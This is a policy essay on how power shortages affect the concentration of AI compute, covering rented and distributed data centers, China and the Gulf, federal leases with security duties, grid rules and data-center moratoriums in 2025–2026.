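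Utilities also hesitate to build expensive lines for young companies that might go bankrupt before their contracts end. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) suggests that this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build their data centers. Rules that clear the queue can favor rich companies too. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that two thirds of data center requests disappear when developers have to pay to keep their places.

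Companies that already have electricity benefit while their rivals wait for it. In the Carnegie paper's financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life.

Ownership of AI compute was becoming more concentrated even without a severe power shortage. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table lists the five largest AI data centers in Epoch AI's figures from late November 2026. The power figures exclude cooling. xAI has been called SpaceXAI since it became part of SpaceX.

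| Site | Owner | Users | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million |

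The same five owners hold the five largest sites, by planned power, that Epoch AI expects by 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest at 2.3 GW, and the others range from 1.5 to 1.9 GW. The ranking may miss some sites, because Epoch AI's database covered only about 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September.

SpaceXAI's place at the top shows that a shortage can also help a newcomer. The company was founded in 2023 and overtook older rivals partly by installing its own turbines, though it had tens of billions of dollars to spend.

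### Renting power

Anthropic uses the two largest sites in the table, though it doesn't own any of the sites listed. Since about June 2026 it has also used all of SpaceXAI's first Memphis site, which has 340 megawatts of computing equipment and cost about $12.9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). A developer can therefore reach the frontier without building a power plant or waiting for a grid connection.

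A company that rents its compute needs a large income. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. It could afford this because its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A start-up with few customers would have to persuade investors to fund similar rents years before it earned anything.

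Renting also leaves a developer dependent on the owner. SpaceXAI builds its own models, so if power became scarcer, it might prefer to use its chips itself when the contract ended. Renting probably lets a few successful developers stay at the frontier without building their own sites, but it doesn't help many new ones reach it.

### Spreading a training run over many sites

A developer that can't get several gigawatts in one place could train a model at several smaller sites. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but has none of the five largest sites, because it has spread its chips over more than a dozen locations.

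In a 2025 study, Epoch AI worked out how a 10-gigawatt training run could use 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber would connect the sites in a ring. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch of training text. The sites would then combine the changes they had calculated and apply the result to every copy before starting the next batch.

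The plan works only if combining the changes takes much less time than processing the text. In Epoch AI's example, the model has 72 trillion parameters and each batch takes about 4.8 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, with a connection that carries 6 million billion bits a second, the time for each exchange is:

*signal delay + model size ÷ bandwidth ≈ 0.02 + 0.19 ≈ 0.22 seconds*

The run has about 1.8 million batches, so the exchanges would add less than five days to 100 days of training. The network would cost about $410 million. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and their chips another $150 billion.

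The 23 sites are hypothetical, and the plants' owners might not offer their spare capacity. Long connections also create more places where a training run can fail, and the developer would need permits in many states. However, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to spread training only when they have no better choice.

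Distributed training removes the need for one enormous grid connection, but a developer would still need $240 billion of buildings and chips, so it would help Google or Microsoft far more than a newcomer. Volunteers could in principle pool their computers over the internet without building anything, but ordinary connections are far too slow to exchange this much data. Epoch AI found that such projects were growing about twentyfold a year but were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

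A shortage would therefore probably concentrate AI development further, mainly by pushing out developers just behind the leaders. Some of those developers might keep up by using compute more efficiently.

### China has the power but not the chips

OpenAI has warned that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI if an "electron gap" with China persists (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*). OpenAI has an interest in the argument, because it wants Washington to speed up the construction of power plants, but the gap is real. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. It plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030, more than the combined capacity of all American power plants. Two thirds of the growth is to come from renewable sources, so dependable capacity will grow by less.

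China also has more spare electricity capacity than the United States. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, says in Roytburg (2025), *AI experts return from China stunned*, that the country has always kept 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, compared with a typical margin of 15 percent on American grids. He says Chinese officials see data centers as a convenient way to use the surplus.

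This surplus has not yet produced the largest AI sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. It estimates the site's power from the number and size of its cooling units, then works out which chips Huawei could have installed there. The central estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or between 5 and 6 percent using Epoch AI's later figure for Colossus 2.

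Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents. The site could reach 388,000 by late 2027, which would still be about a quarter of what Colossus 2 has now.

Chinese chips also need more electricity for the same work. Horinger's operating buildings have 170 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). They provide about 0.48 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, compared with about 1.2 million at Colossus 2. (The earlier figure of 1.6 million per gigawatt for Colossus 2 combined a newer compute figure with an older power figure.) China has enough electricity to run these chips even though they need 2.5 times as much, so its greater problem is having too few of them.

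*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calculates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip production will be 1 to 2 percent of America's in 2026. American export controls limit the chips China can buy, as well as the equipment and memory it can use to make its own. China's supply of high-bandwidth memory should improve by 2028, but Epoch AI expects that Nvidia will then get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from almost three times in 2026.

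Chinese companies are building sites faster than Huawei can fill them with chips. A campus that Envision completed in Inner Mongolia in August can hold a million AI chips, according to China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By the end of March, Huawei had sold only 907,000 of its 910C chips in total. The developer DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale site in the same region, but its schedule depends on Huawei's output. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to use the first 160,000 chips to serve users, not to train models.

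### How long an American shortage would have to last

In 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14 percent. If the two countries' compute grew by constant factors each year, China would catch up after:

*years = ln (75 ÷ 14) ÷ ln (Chinese growth ÷ American growth)*

Suppose Chinese compute grew 2.6 times a year, the present world rate. If American power stopped growing and American compute grew only 1.4 times a year, from better chips alone, China would catch up in about 2.7 years. If American compute grew 1.8 times a year, as in the case where power grows more slowly, China would catch up in about 4.6 years.

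China probably couldn't grow that fast with its own chips. Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia had about as much AI compute as Colossus 1, and that this was 17 percent of the national total. If both figures count compute the same way, the whole country had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 has today. Growing 2.6-fold in a year would require another 2.6 million. All the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March come to about 0.7 million.

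Imports could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 draws about as much power as an H100, so three million would need roughly 5 GW, which China could supply far more easily than the United States. China's electricity would therefore become a much greater advantage if Washington relaxed its export controls or Huawei caught up, which Somala and Bye think unlikely by 2030.

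Compute is also an imperfect guide to who leads. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China ahead in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud computing. But it rates the two sides level in AI models.

### What the Gulf can offer

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has both electricity and access to American chips. Its government can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large data center there starts running 22 months after approval, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI, on a campus planned for 5 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Nagraj reports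 in *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) that the first two buildings, which will use 200 megawatts, are complete.

These buildings would be of little use without permission from Washington. The UAE spent years seeking the right to buy advanced AI chips in bulk and received it in July 2026, after helping the United States in its military campaign in the region, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The Gulf also has capital. Its investment funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 to 30 billion financing round for OpenAI in November (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

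But the region's electricity supply is small. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. The 5 GW campus alone could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). War is also a risk. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long conflict would drop the UAE from first to sixth among the ten countries they compare.

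| | United States | China | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated per year | about 4,400 TWh | 10,600 TWh | just over 800 TWh |
| Large AI site | Colossus 2, 1.48 million H100-equivalents | VNET Bayin Ulanqab, 0.12 million | Stargate UAE, about 0.25 million in its first stage |
| Access to the best chips | almost unrestricted | barred by American export controls | needs American permission |
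| Main obstacle | time to connect power | chips | permission, war and the size of the grid |

A place with available power attracts frontier work only if developers can also get chips, capital and permission there. China lacks the chips, and the Gulf depends on the United States for both chips and permission. A shortage limited to the United States would therefore be more likely to lead American companies to build data centers abroad than to put foreign companies in the lead.

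Small differences in profit would determine how many companies leave the United States. In the Carnegie model, one more year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. But the UAE's advantage over the United States is worth only 3.5 percent of a data center's lifetime value, while raising revenue by 5 percent would add 8.5 percent. A company that could charge its customers slightly more by staying would have little reason to move.

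### Fewer developers and safety

Regulators can supervise five developers more easily than fifty. The 2025 workshop paper *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that large data centers make AI easier to govern because they are easy to detect and belong to a few organizations. Cottier and Bye's work on Horinger supports this, since they could use images of cooling fans and water vapor to tell which buildings were running.

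Spreading training over many sites would make the chips harder to track, but perhaps not by much. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute regulation, say the fears are overstated. Even if the number of data centers grows, only about a dozen companies own them. Renting chips complicates supervision. An inspector at New Carlisle, for example, would find Amazon's chips running Anthropic's models, so a safety rule would have to specify what each company must do.

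A small group can also reach agreements more easily. If each developer must trust all the others before it slows down, a pause among five developers requires trust between 10 pairs, compared with 190 pairs among twenty. A pause among five is still difficult, but each can watch the other four closely.

The same concentration gives a few executives great power. If three companies controlled most of the world's AI labor, they could decide which businesses and governments got it and on what terms. Outside researchers might lack the compute to check the companies' safety claims. A government that depended on one of these companies for its defense might hesitate to punish it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that authoritarian rulers have always needed workers and soldiers, who might refuse to cooperate, and that advanced AI could make these people less necessary. A company that replaced its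 researchers with AI would likewise lose employees who might have objected to a dangerous project or reported it.

A shortage would also favor the developers with the most money, the best connections to utilities and the greatest willingness to use permissive rules, as xAI did when it put its turbines across the state line. These qualities have little to do with safety. If the most careful developer were short of power, less careful rivals could be left to lead at the frontier. Having fewer developers at the frontier makes safety rules easier to enforce, but does little for safety if governments fail to write those rules.

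### Moving abroad and safety

When a data center moves abroad, its home country loses some control over it. An American state can't inspect a site in Abu Dhabi or attach conditions to its permits. The federal government keeps more influence, because it can still regulate OpenAI as an American company and attach conditions to chip exports. That influence would weaken if a foreign developer ran the site or good chips became available elsewhere.

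The host government also gains influence, because it can tax the site, inspect it and limit what its operators do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare such countries to oil exporters and argue that a country with even a few percent of the world's compute could do real damage by threatening to switch it off. An international safety agreement would then need the consent of more governments, some of which might want something unrelated in exchange. RAND also warns that moving AI infrastructure abroad could increase the theft of American technology. A stolen model could end up with people who would remove its safeguards.

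Competition between countries could do more harm than the move itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies will feel more pressure to cut corners on safety as the race gets closer, so they want democratic countries to build data centers together and keep a clear lead. They say they want to shift relative progress, not speed up construction overall. But most of their proposals would speed up construction in democratic countries, and China might respond by building faster too.

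How much pressure an American power shortage created would depend partly on how leaders judged the AI race. Leaders who looked at chips would see a large American lead that could survive a year or two of slow growth in electricity supply, while those who looked at electricity or the quality of Chinese models might conclude that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

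## The proposal to tie power and federal sites to safety obligations

When companies are short of electricity, a government can bargain by offering a quick grid connection, a permit or public land. In return, it could ask a developer to protect its models from theft, let government experts test them, report accidents, or install a way to shut the site down in an emergency. A developer that refused could still build, but would have to find its own land and power.

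How many safety obligations a developer would accept depends mainly on how much time the government could save it. At the rate in the Carnegie model described earlier, a year's delay would cost a one-gigawatt American site about $5.5 billion over its life. A federal offer that brought the site into operation three months sooner would therefore be worth about $1.4 billion, and the developer would gain by accepting any obligations that cost less than that.

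### The duties in order 14141

President Biden made an offer of this kind in executive order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, signed on January 14, 2025. He directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers, which could train models about as good as the best at the time. Companies would compete for the sites by submitting plans for training and security. The target was for the data centers to be fully operating by the end of 2027.

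The order listed ten terms for the departments to include in the leases, as far as their legal powers and the national interest allowed. Four dealt with the security and risks of the AI.

| Subject | What the lease was to require |
|---|---|
| Security | Follow government-chosen standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, covering model weights as well as equipment |
| Evaluations | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, to help it evaluate models developed, run or stored at the site |
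| National security | Join regular assessments of models developed there, and give the government access on terms no worse than the market's |
| Investors | Report who was funding the site and the models on it, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk |

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, so a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The other six terms covered matters such as construction dates, costs and American-made chips. Leaseholders also had to buy enough new clean power to match their consumption in every hour.

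The evaluation duty came closest to a safety rule. It applied to any model run at the site, so a developer could not have avoided it by training a model elsewhere and using the federal site only to serve customers. But the order called for a memorandum of understanding, which usually has little legal force. None of the ten terms required a model to pass a test, required an emergency shutdown, or let the government stop a training run.

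President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in a single sentence of order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticized the old order's "DEI and climate requirements," but the revocation also removed its security and evaluation terms. Order 14318 offers large data centers federal land, faster permits and financial support, and attaches no AI safety duties. The Energy Department had not yet invited bids for its sites, so there were no signed leases that might have preserved the old terms.

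### Federal sites since the revocation

The Department of Energy named 16 candidate sites in April 2025. In July, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, the department narrowed them to four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

The department is offering land and quicker environmental reviews, but not electricity. It made up to 100,000 acres available at its Idaho site, but developers can't use the site's power network or water rights, and the department won't supply a fiber connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. A developer short of power would still have to build a plant or reach an agreement with a utility.

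The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) sets out the terms for leasing about 245 acres at Oak Ridge. Bidders must be American companies with majority American ownership. The department checks them for foreign influence throughout the lease, and they must report any change of ownership within 15 business days. They must also submit a plan for protecting against cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. If a serious risk remains, the department can end the lease.

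These terms keep part of order 14141's approach to security, but the security plan falls under one of the two least important factors in choosing a winner. The department gives most weight to what the government would earn and to the bidder's finances. Under order 14318, the department also no longer has to ask for model evaluations.

Progress has been slow. In July 2026, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency announced that it had chosen the government contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River (NNSA 2026). The project would combine a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site generation, using gas at first and nuclear power later. The data center would account for only 1 to 3 percent of the power Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need by 2030. A developer could still train a leading model at a site of that size, but one that disliked the terms could train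 its most sensitive models elsewhere.

### Conditions that protect the grid

Large data centers already face many conditions when they connect to the grid, but most have nothing to do with AI safety. A grid operator needs to know how much power a site will draw and how quickly it can cut back, just as it would for an aluminum smelter. An AI safety condition depends on what the computers are doing, which grid operators don't have the staff or data to judge.

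Texas's Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), a 2025 law, is an example of a grid condition. It requires new customers that need at least 75 megawatts to help pay for connection studies and to tell the grid operator about their backup generators. Those that connect after 2025 must also be able to reduce their use of the grid when the operator has to start cutting customers off.

A grid operator can order a data center to stop drawing power from the grid only to protect the electricity supply, so it could not use such an order as the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model that a safety agreement could require. A site with enough backup generation can also comply with the order and keep its chips running.

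The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most other American grids. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting customers with loads above 50 megawatts (Wilson and Li, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). FERC gave each operator its own instructions, which fell short of what the Trump administration had suggested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* (2026). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

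Five operators had responded by November 19, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes other proposals to make data centers' demand more flexible, have large customers bring their own generating capacity, and make it clearer who pays for connections. These are still proposals, and they concern the reliability and cost of electricity.

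The word "testing" in rules about data centers doesn't always refer to testing AI models. In May 2026, NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, required power companies to take seven actions on the risks from data centers. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) lists monitoring, testing and operational controls among them. These actions aim to keep the grid stable when a large site suddenly changes its consumption, so a site could pass every electrical test and still run a dangerous AI model.

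### Designs for a security bargain

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published the most detailed plan for giving AI companies energy in exchange for better security. In early 2025 it proposed "special compute zones," where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW each. IFP argues that competition makes AI companies spend too little on security. A company that paid for protection against the best state-backed hackers might fall behind rivals that didn't, although the public would suffer if a hostile state stole a powerful model. IFP considers faster access to energy the most valuable benefit the government can offer these companies, so making it conditional on strong security would make security spending a sensible business decision.

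Under the plan, the government would speed up permits, help finance new kinds of power plants, and give data center suppliers priority for turbines and transformers. Arnab Datta of IFP blames litigation risk for slow permits, and in *Compute in America* gives the example of the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which took about a decade to win approval.

In return, companies would have to meet existing federal standards, including the top level of the Defense Department's security certification for contractors and the "High" level for government cloud services. IFP concedes that these standards would not be enough against the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants intelligence agencies to screen staff, check hardware shipments and stage attacks on the data centers to find weaknesses.

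IFP wrote its plan while order 14141 was still in force. It criticized the order for requiring clean power, doing too little to speed up permits, and setting security terms that were too weak. Order 14318 dropped the clean-power rule and simplified permits, but it also dropped the security terms that IFP wanted to strengthen. A government worried about a shortage may give developers what they want without asking for anything in return.

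The plan also does more for security than for other kinds of safety. Preventing theft doesn't show whether a model is dangerous when its owner uses it, so the plan would need to require evaluations as well.

Other proposals apply similar ideas at different levels of government. CFG, a European think tank, proposes special compute zones to help the European Union triple its data center capacity within five to seven years and run its most critical AI on secure European systems. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers* recommends that local governments create a special zoning permit for data centers that they could revoke if the owner broke its conditions.

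### Who has the legal authority

The federal government has its clearest authority over land it owns, because it can refuse to sign a lease. The Energy Department leases its sites under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and can reject a transfer or sublease at Oak Ridge "for any justifiable reason."

The federal government has much weaker authority over grid connections than over federal sites. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, while states regulate most sales to customers. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of grid operator PJM's plan for large customers, including a rule that would have cut supply to those without new generation to match their demand. It found that the rule intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). A grid operator would find it even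 harder to defend a rule about AI models against these objections.

IFP proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president intervene in the economy to supply goods needed for national defense. Under the act, the government could offer loans with security conditions. It could also order manufacturers to fill orders for data center equipment before other customers' orders. IFP argues that the act might let agencies skip some environmental reviews, but admits this would break with current practice.

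Federal money has come with conditions before. Chipmakers that applied for subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department can take the money back if they break the conditions. But AI developers may need a quick grid connection more than a federal loan, and the government has less authority over grid connections.

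### When the site's owner does not develop the model

Because AI developers rent many of the largest sites, conditions on a site may bind a company that doesn't control the AI there. Order 14141 allowed different companies to own and operate a site, but its evaluation duty applied only to companies that owned or operated one under a government contract. If Amazon had held a lease and rented the chips to Anthropic, Amazon might have had to sign an agreement about models it did not control. The AI Safety Institute would still have needed Anthropic's help to test them.

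IFP's plan avoids this gap by placing security duties on builders, operators and users. A lease could do the same by requiring the owner to put the duties in every customer's contract. Oak Ridge bidders must say who will use the data center, so the government would know whom to approach. The department's power to approve subleases may not help, because a developer can rent computing time without leasing any part of the building.

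### Building somewhere else

Developers can avoid conditions on grid connections by generating their own power. If on-site plants come to supply most new data centers, as SemiAnalysis expects, the conditions could leave most of them uncovered, though some will keep a grid connection. Nixon Peabody expects new rules to make data centers beside power plants pay full transmission charges if they use more than 50 megawatts. A fully separate gas-powered site still needs an air permit, but an air-quality agency has no obvious authority to demand model evaluations.

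A developer can also move to another state or country, so a state that imposed safety duties on its own might lose data centers to its neighbors. Federal terms would prevent this only if they applied to something developers needed everywhere. The terms of a federal lease at Oak Ridge, for example, wouldn't apply to a private site in Texas.

The Gulf states can offer cheap energy and capital. IFP replies that the United States has better data center engineers and stronger protection against theft, and that companies building abroad risk new limits on the chips they can import. The Carnegie estimates suggest that delay would matter more than the cost of compliance. They put a typical site in the United Arab Emirates only two months ahead of one in the United States. A security review that ran alongside construction would hardly change that gap, but one that delayed the start of construction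 by a year would drive some companies away.

### After the site is running

A developer needs the government most before its site opens, when it still lacks land, permits and power, but most of the risk from the developer's models comes later. The Energy Department expects data centers at Oak Ridge to operate for at least 10 years. IFP puts the useful life of AI chips at around four years, so an operator might replace all its chips twice in that time. Duties written for today's models would soon be out of date. Order 14141 partly allowed for this by requiring the Defense Department to review its rules on hardware security every year.

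The government's strongest penalty is to end the lease. At Oak Ridge, the leaseholder would then have to restore the land at its own expense, unless the government chose to keep the buildings. With tens of billions of dollars at stake, officials might hesitate to end a lease over anything short of a disaster. Local officials could face the same problem with AI Now's permits, since closing a site would also cost them tax revenue. Smaller penalties, such as fines, repayment of subsidies or refusal to allow an expansion, would be easier to use.

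Closing a site might not stop a dangerous model, because the developer could run a copy elsewhere. To prevent that, the contract would have to bind the developer wherever it ran the model, much as ordinary regulation does.

### Regulating developers directly

Congress could impose safety duties on developers without offering them land or power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

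Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models harmed third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is weaker in that it sets no binding federal safety standards.

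Duties like these would still apply if the developer moved to a rented building or a site with its own gas plant. They would also apply to data centers that already have power, which a bargain over new connections can't cover. But they are hard to pass, and even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures wouldn't start for another 18 months.

A president can attach conditions to federal leases without Congress, but the leases take time. A year after the Energy Department chose its four sites, it was only beginning to negotiate at Savannah River. The next president can also revoke an order before any company has signed a lease, as happened with order 14141. A signed lease would be harder to undo, although a later administration could decline to enforce it.

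Leases could still be useful alongside a law, especially for the physical security of data centers. The Oak Ridge terms let officials enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. An evaluator working inside an AI company might not have that right, because the company may not own the building where its model runs.

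## The proposal to slow AI by blocking data-center power

Some people who want to slow AI propose stopping data-center construction. Congress has passed none of the bills that would regulate the most capable models, and outsiders can't easily see what a developer is training. But a data center is a large building that needs land, permits and electricity, so a town council, state agency or utility regulator can delay it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents a construction ban as a "reasonable pause" in AI development to keep humanity safe, and says Congress is far behind in understanding the technology.

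Most opponents of data centers have reasons other than slowing AI. Voters worry about water and electricity demand, noise and land use, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over utility bills and pollution. In a November 2026 exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects, so it can't show how many of these voters feared AI itself.

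People who live near data centers and people who want to slow AI would accept different solutions. A quiet data center that paid for its own power and used little water might satisfy its neighbors, but it would be just as useful for training a dangerous model.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on March 25, 2026. The text of Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers sites of any size that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very high-power server racks. This is broader than the description in many news reports, which often call the bill a ban on new data centers above 20 megawatts, enough power for about 11,000 H100s.

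Developers would have to stop work already under way and could not upgrade existing sites. If replacing old chips counted as an upgrade, the bill would be stricter than the fixed power ceiling described earlier, because American compute could not grow even through better chips.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that did all of the following:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
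- prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it creates
- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment
- let affected communities reject them
- deny them subsidies and require union jobs

The bill also addresses the objection that companies would build abroad instead. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The ban would stop an American company from moving its Nvidia chips to the Gulf, but China could still use chips made by Huawei.

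Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Associated Press judged in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

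### The pauses in New York and Texas

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. The order tells the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing unfinished permit applications for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts while another agency studies their effects. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* notes that the order leaves local permits alone and exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. These terms do little to single out dangerous AI, because they would delay a large site that stored business records but not one used mainly for research.

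Hochul's office says the freeze will last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit (Jones Day, *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). In June the legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

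Texas matters more to AI because developers want to build far more there. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data center in the grid queue before any could go ahead. The grid operator paused its studies of customers needing at least 75 megawatts. About 300 large data centers could be delayed, but the order did not cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

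Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits on September 21. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that some construction permits kept passing through the state's automated filing system until advocacy groups noticed. The environmental agency then suspended 17 approvals and required applications on paper. It was issuing permits again by November 16, less than two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for reelection.

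The permit freeze had lasted eight weeks. The grid audit is due on December 10, and as of August the pause had not yet changed the April 2027 deadline for the grid studies, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*. A longer pause may follow, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, campaigned for a moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents.

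### The local votes of November 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 of the results favored restrictions or went against development. Bonatesta (2026) breaks down the results for the election website Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Voters approved full bans | 5 |
| Voters approved partial bans | 12 |
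| Voters approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Voters approved zoning rules, voter-approval rules or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Voters rejected rezoning or other steps toward construction | 6 |
| Voters opposed data centers in non-binding votes | 9 |
| Voters rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Ohio held 21 of the votes, and its voters approved three of the full bans and eight of the partial ones. In four Ohio towns, the ban covers only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. These votes are strong evidence of public feeling, but each applies only within one town or county. Arkansas and North Dakota were due to hold three more local votes in December.

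Opponents have come close to winning a statewide moratorium. Legislators in 14 states proposed one in early 2026, and Maine's failed by a single House vote, according to *Q1 2026*, a report by Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers. In most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction by August, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

### Lawsuits against moratoriums

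Developers have begun to sue cities over data-center moratoria. Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are 'Unconstitutional,' Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes federal cases against Nashville, the Michigan city of Wixom and the Ohio city of Urbana. In Nashville, the developer DC Blox argues that the city aimed its moratorium at one company, and so denied it due process and equal treatment.

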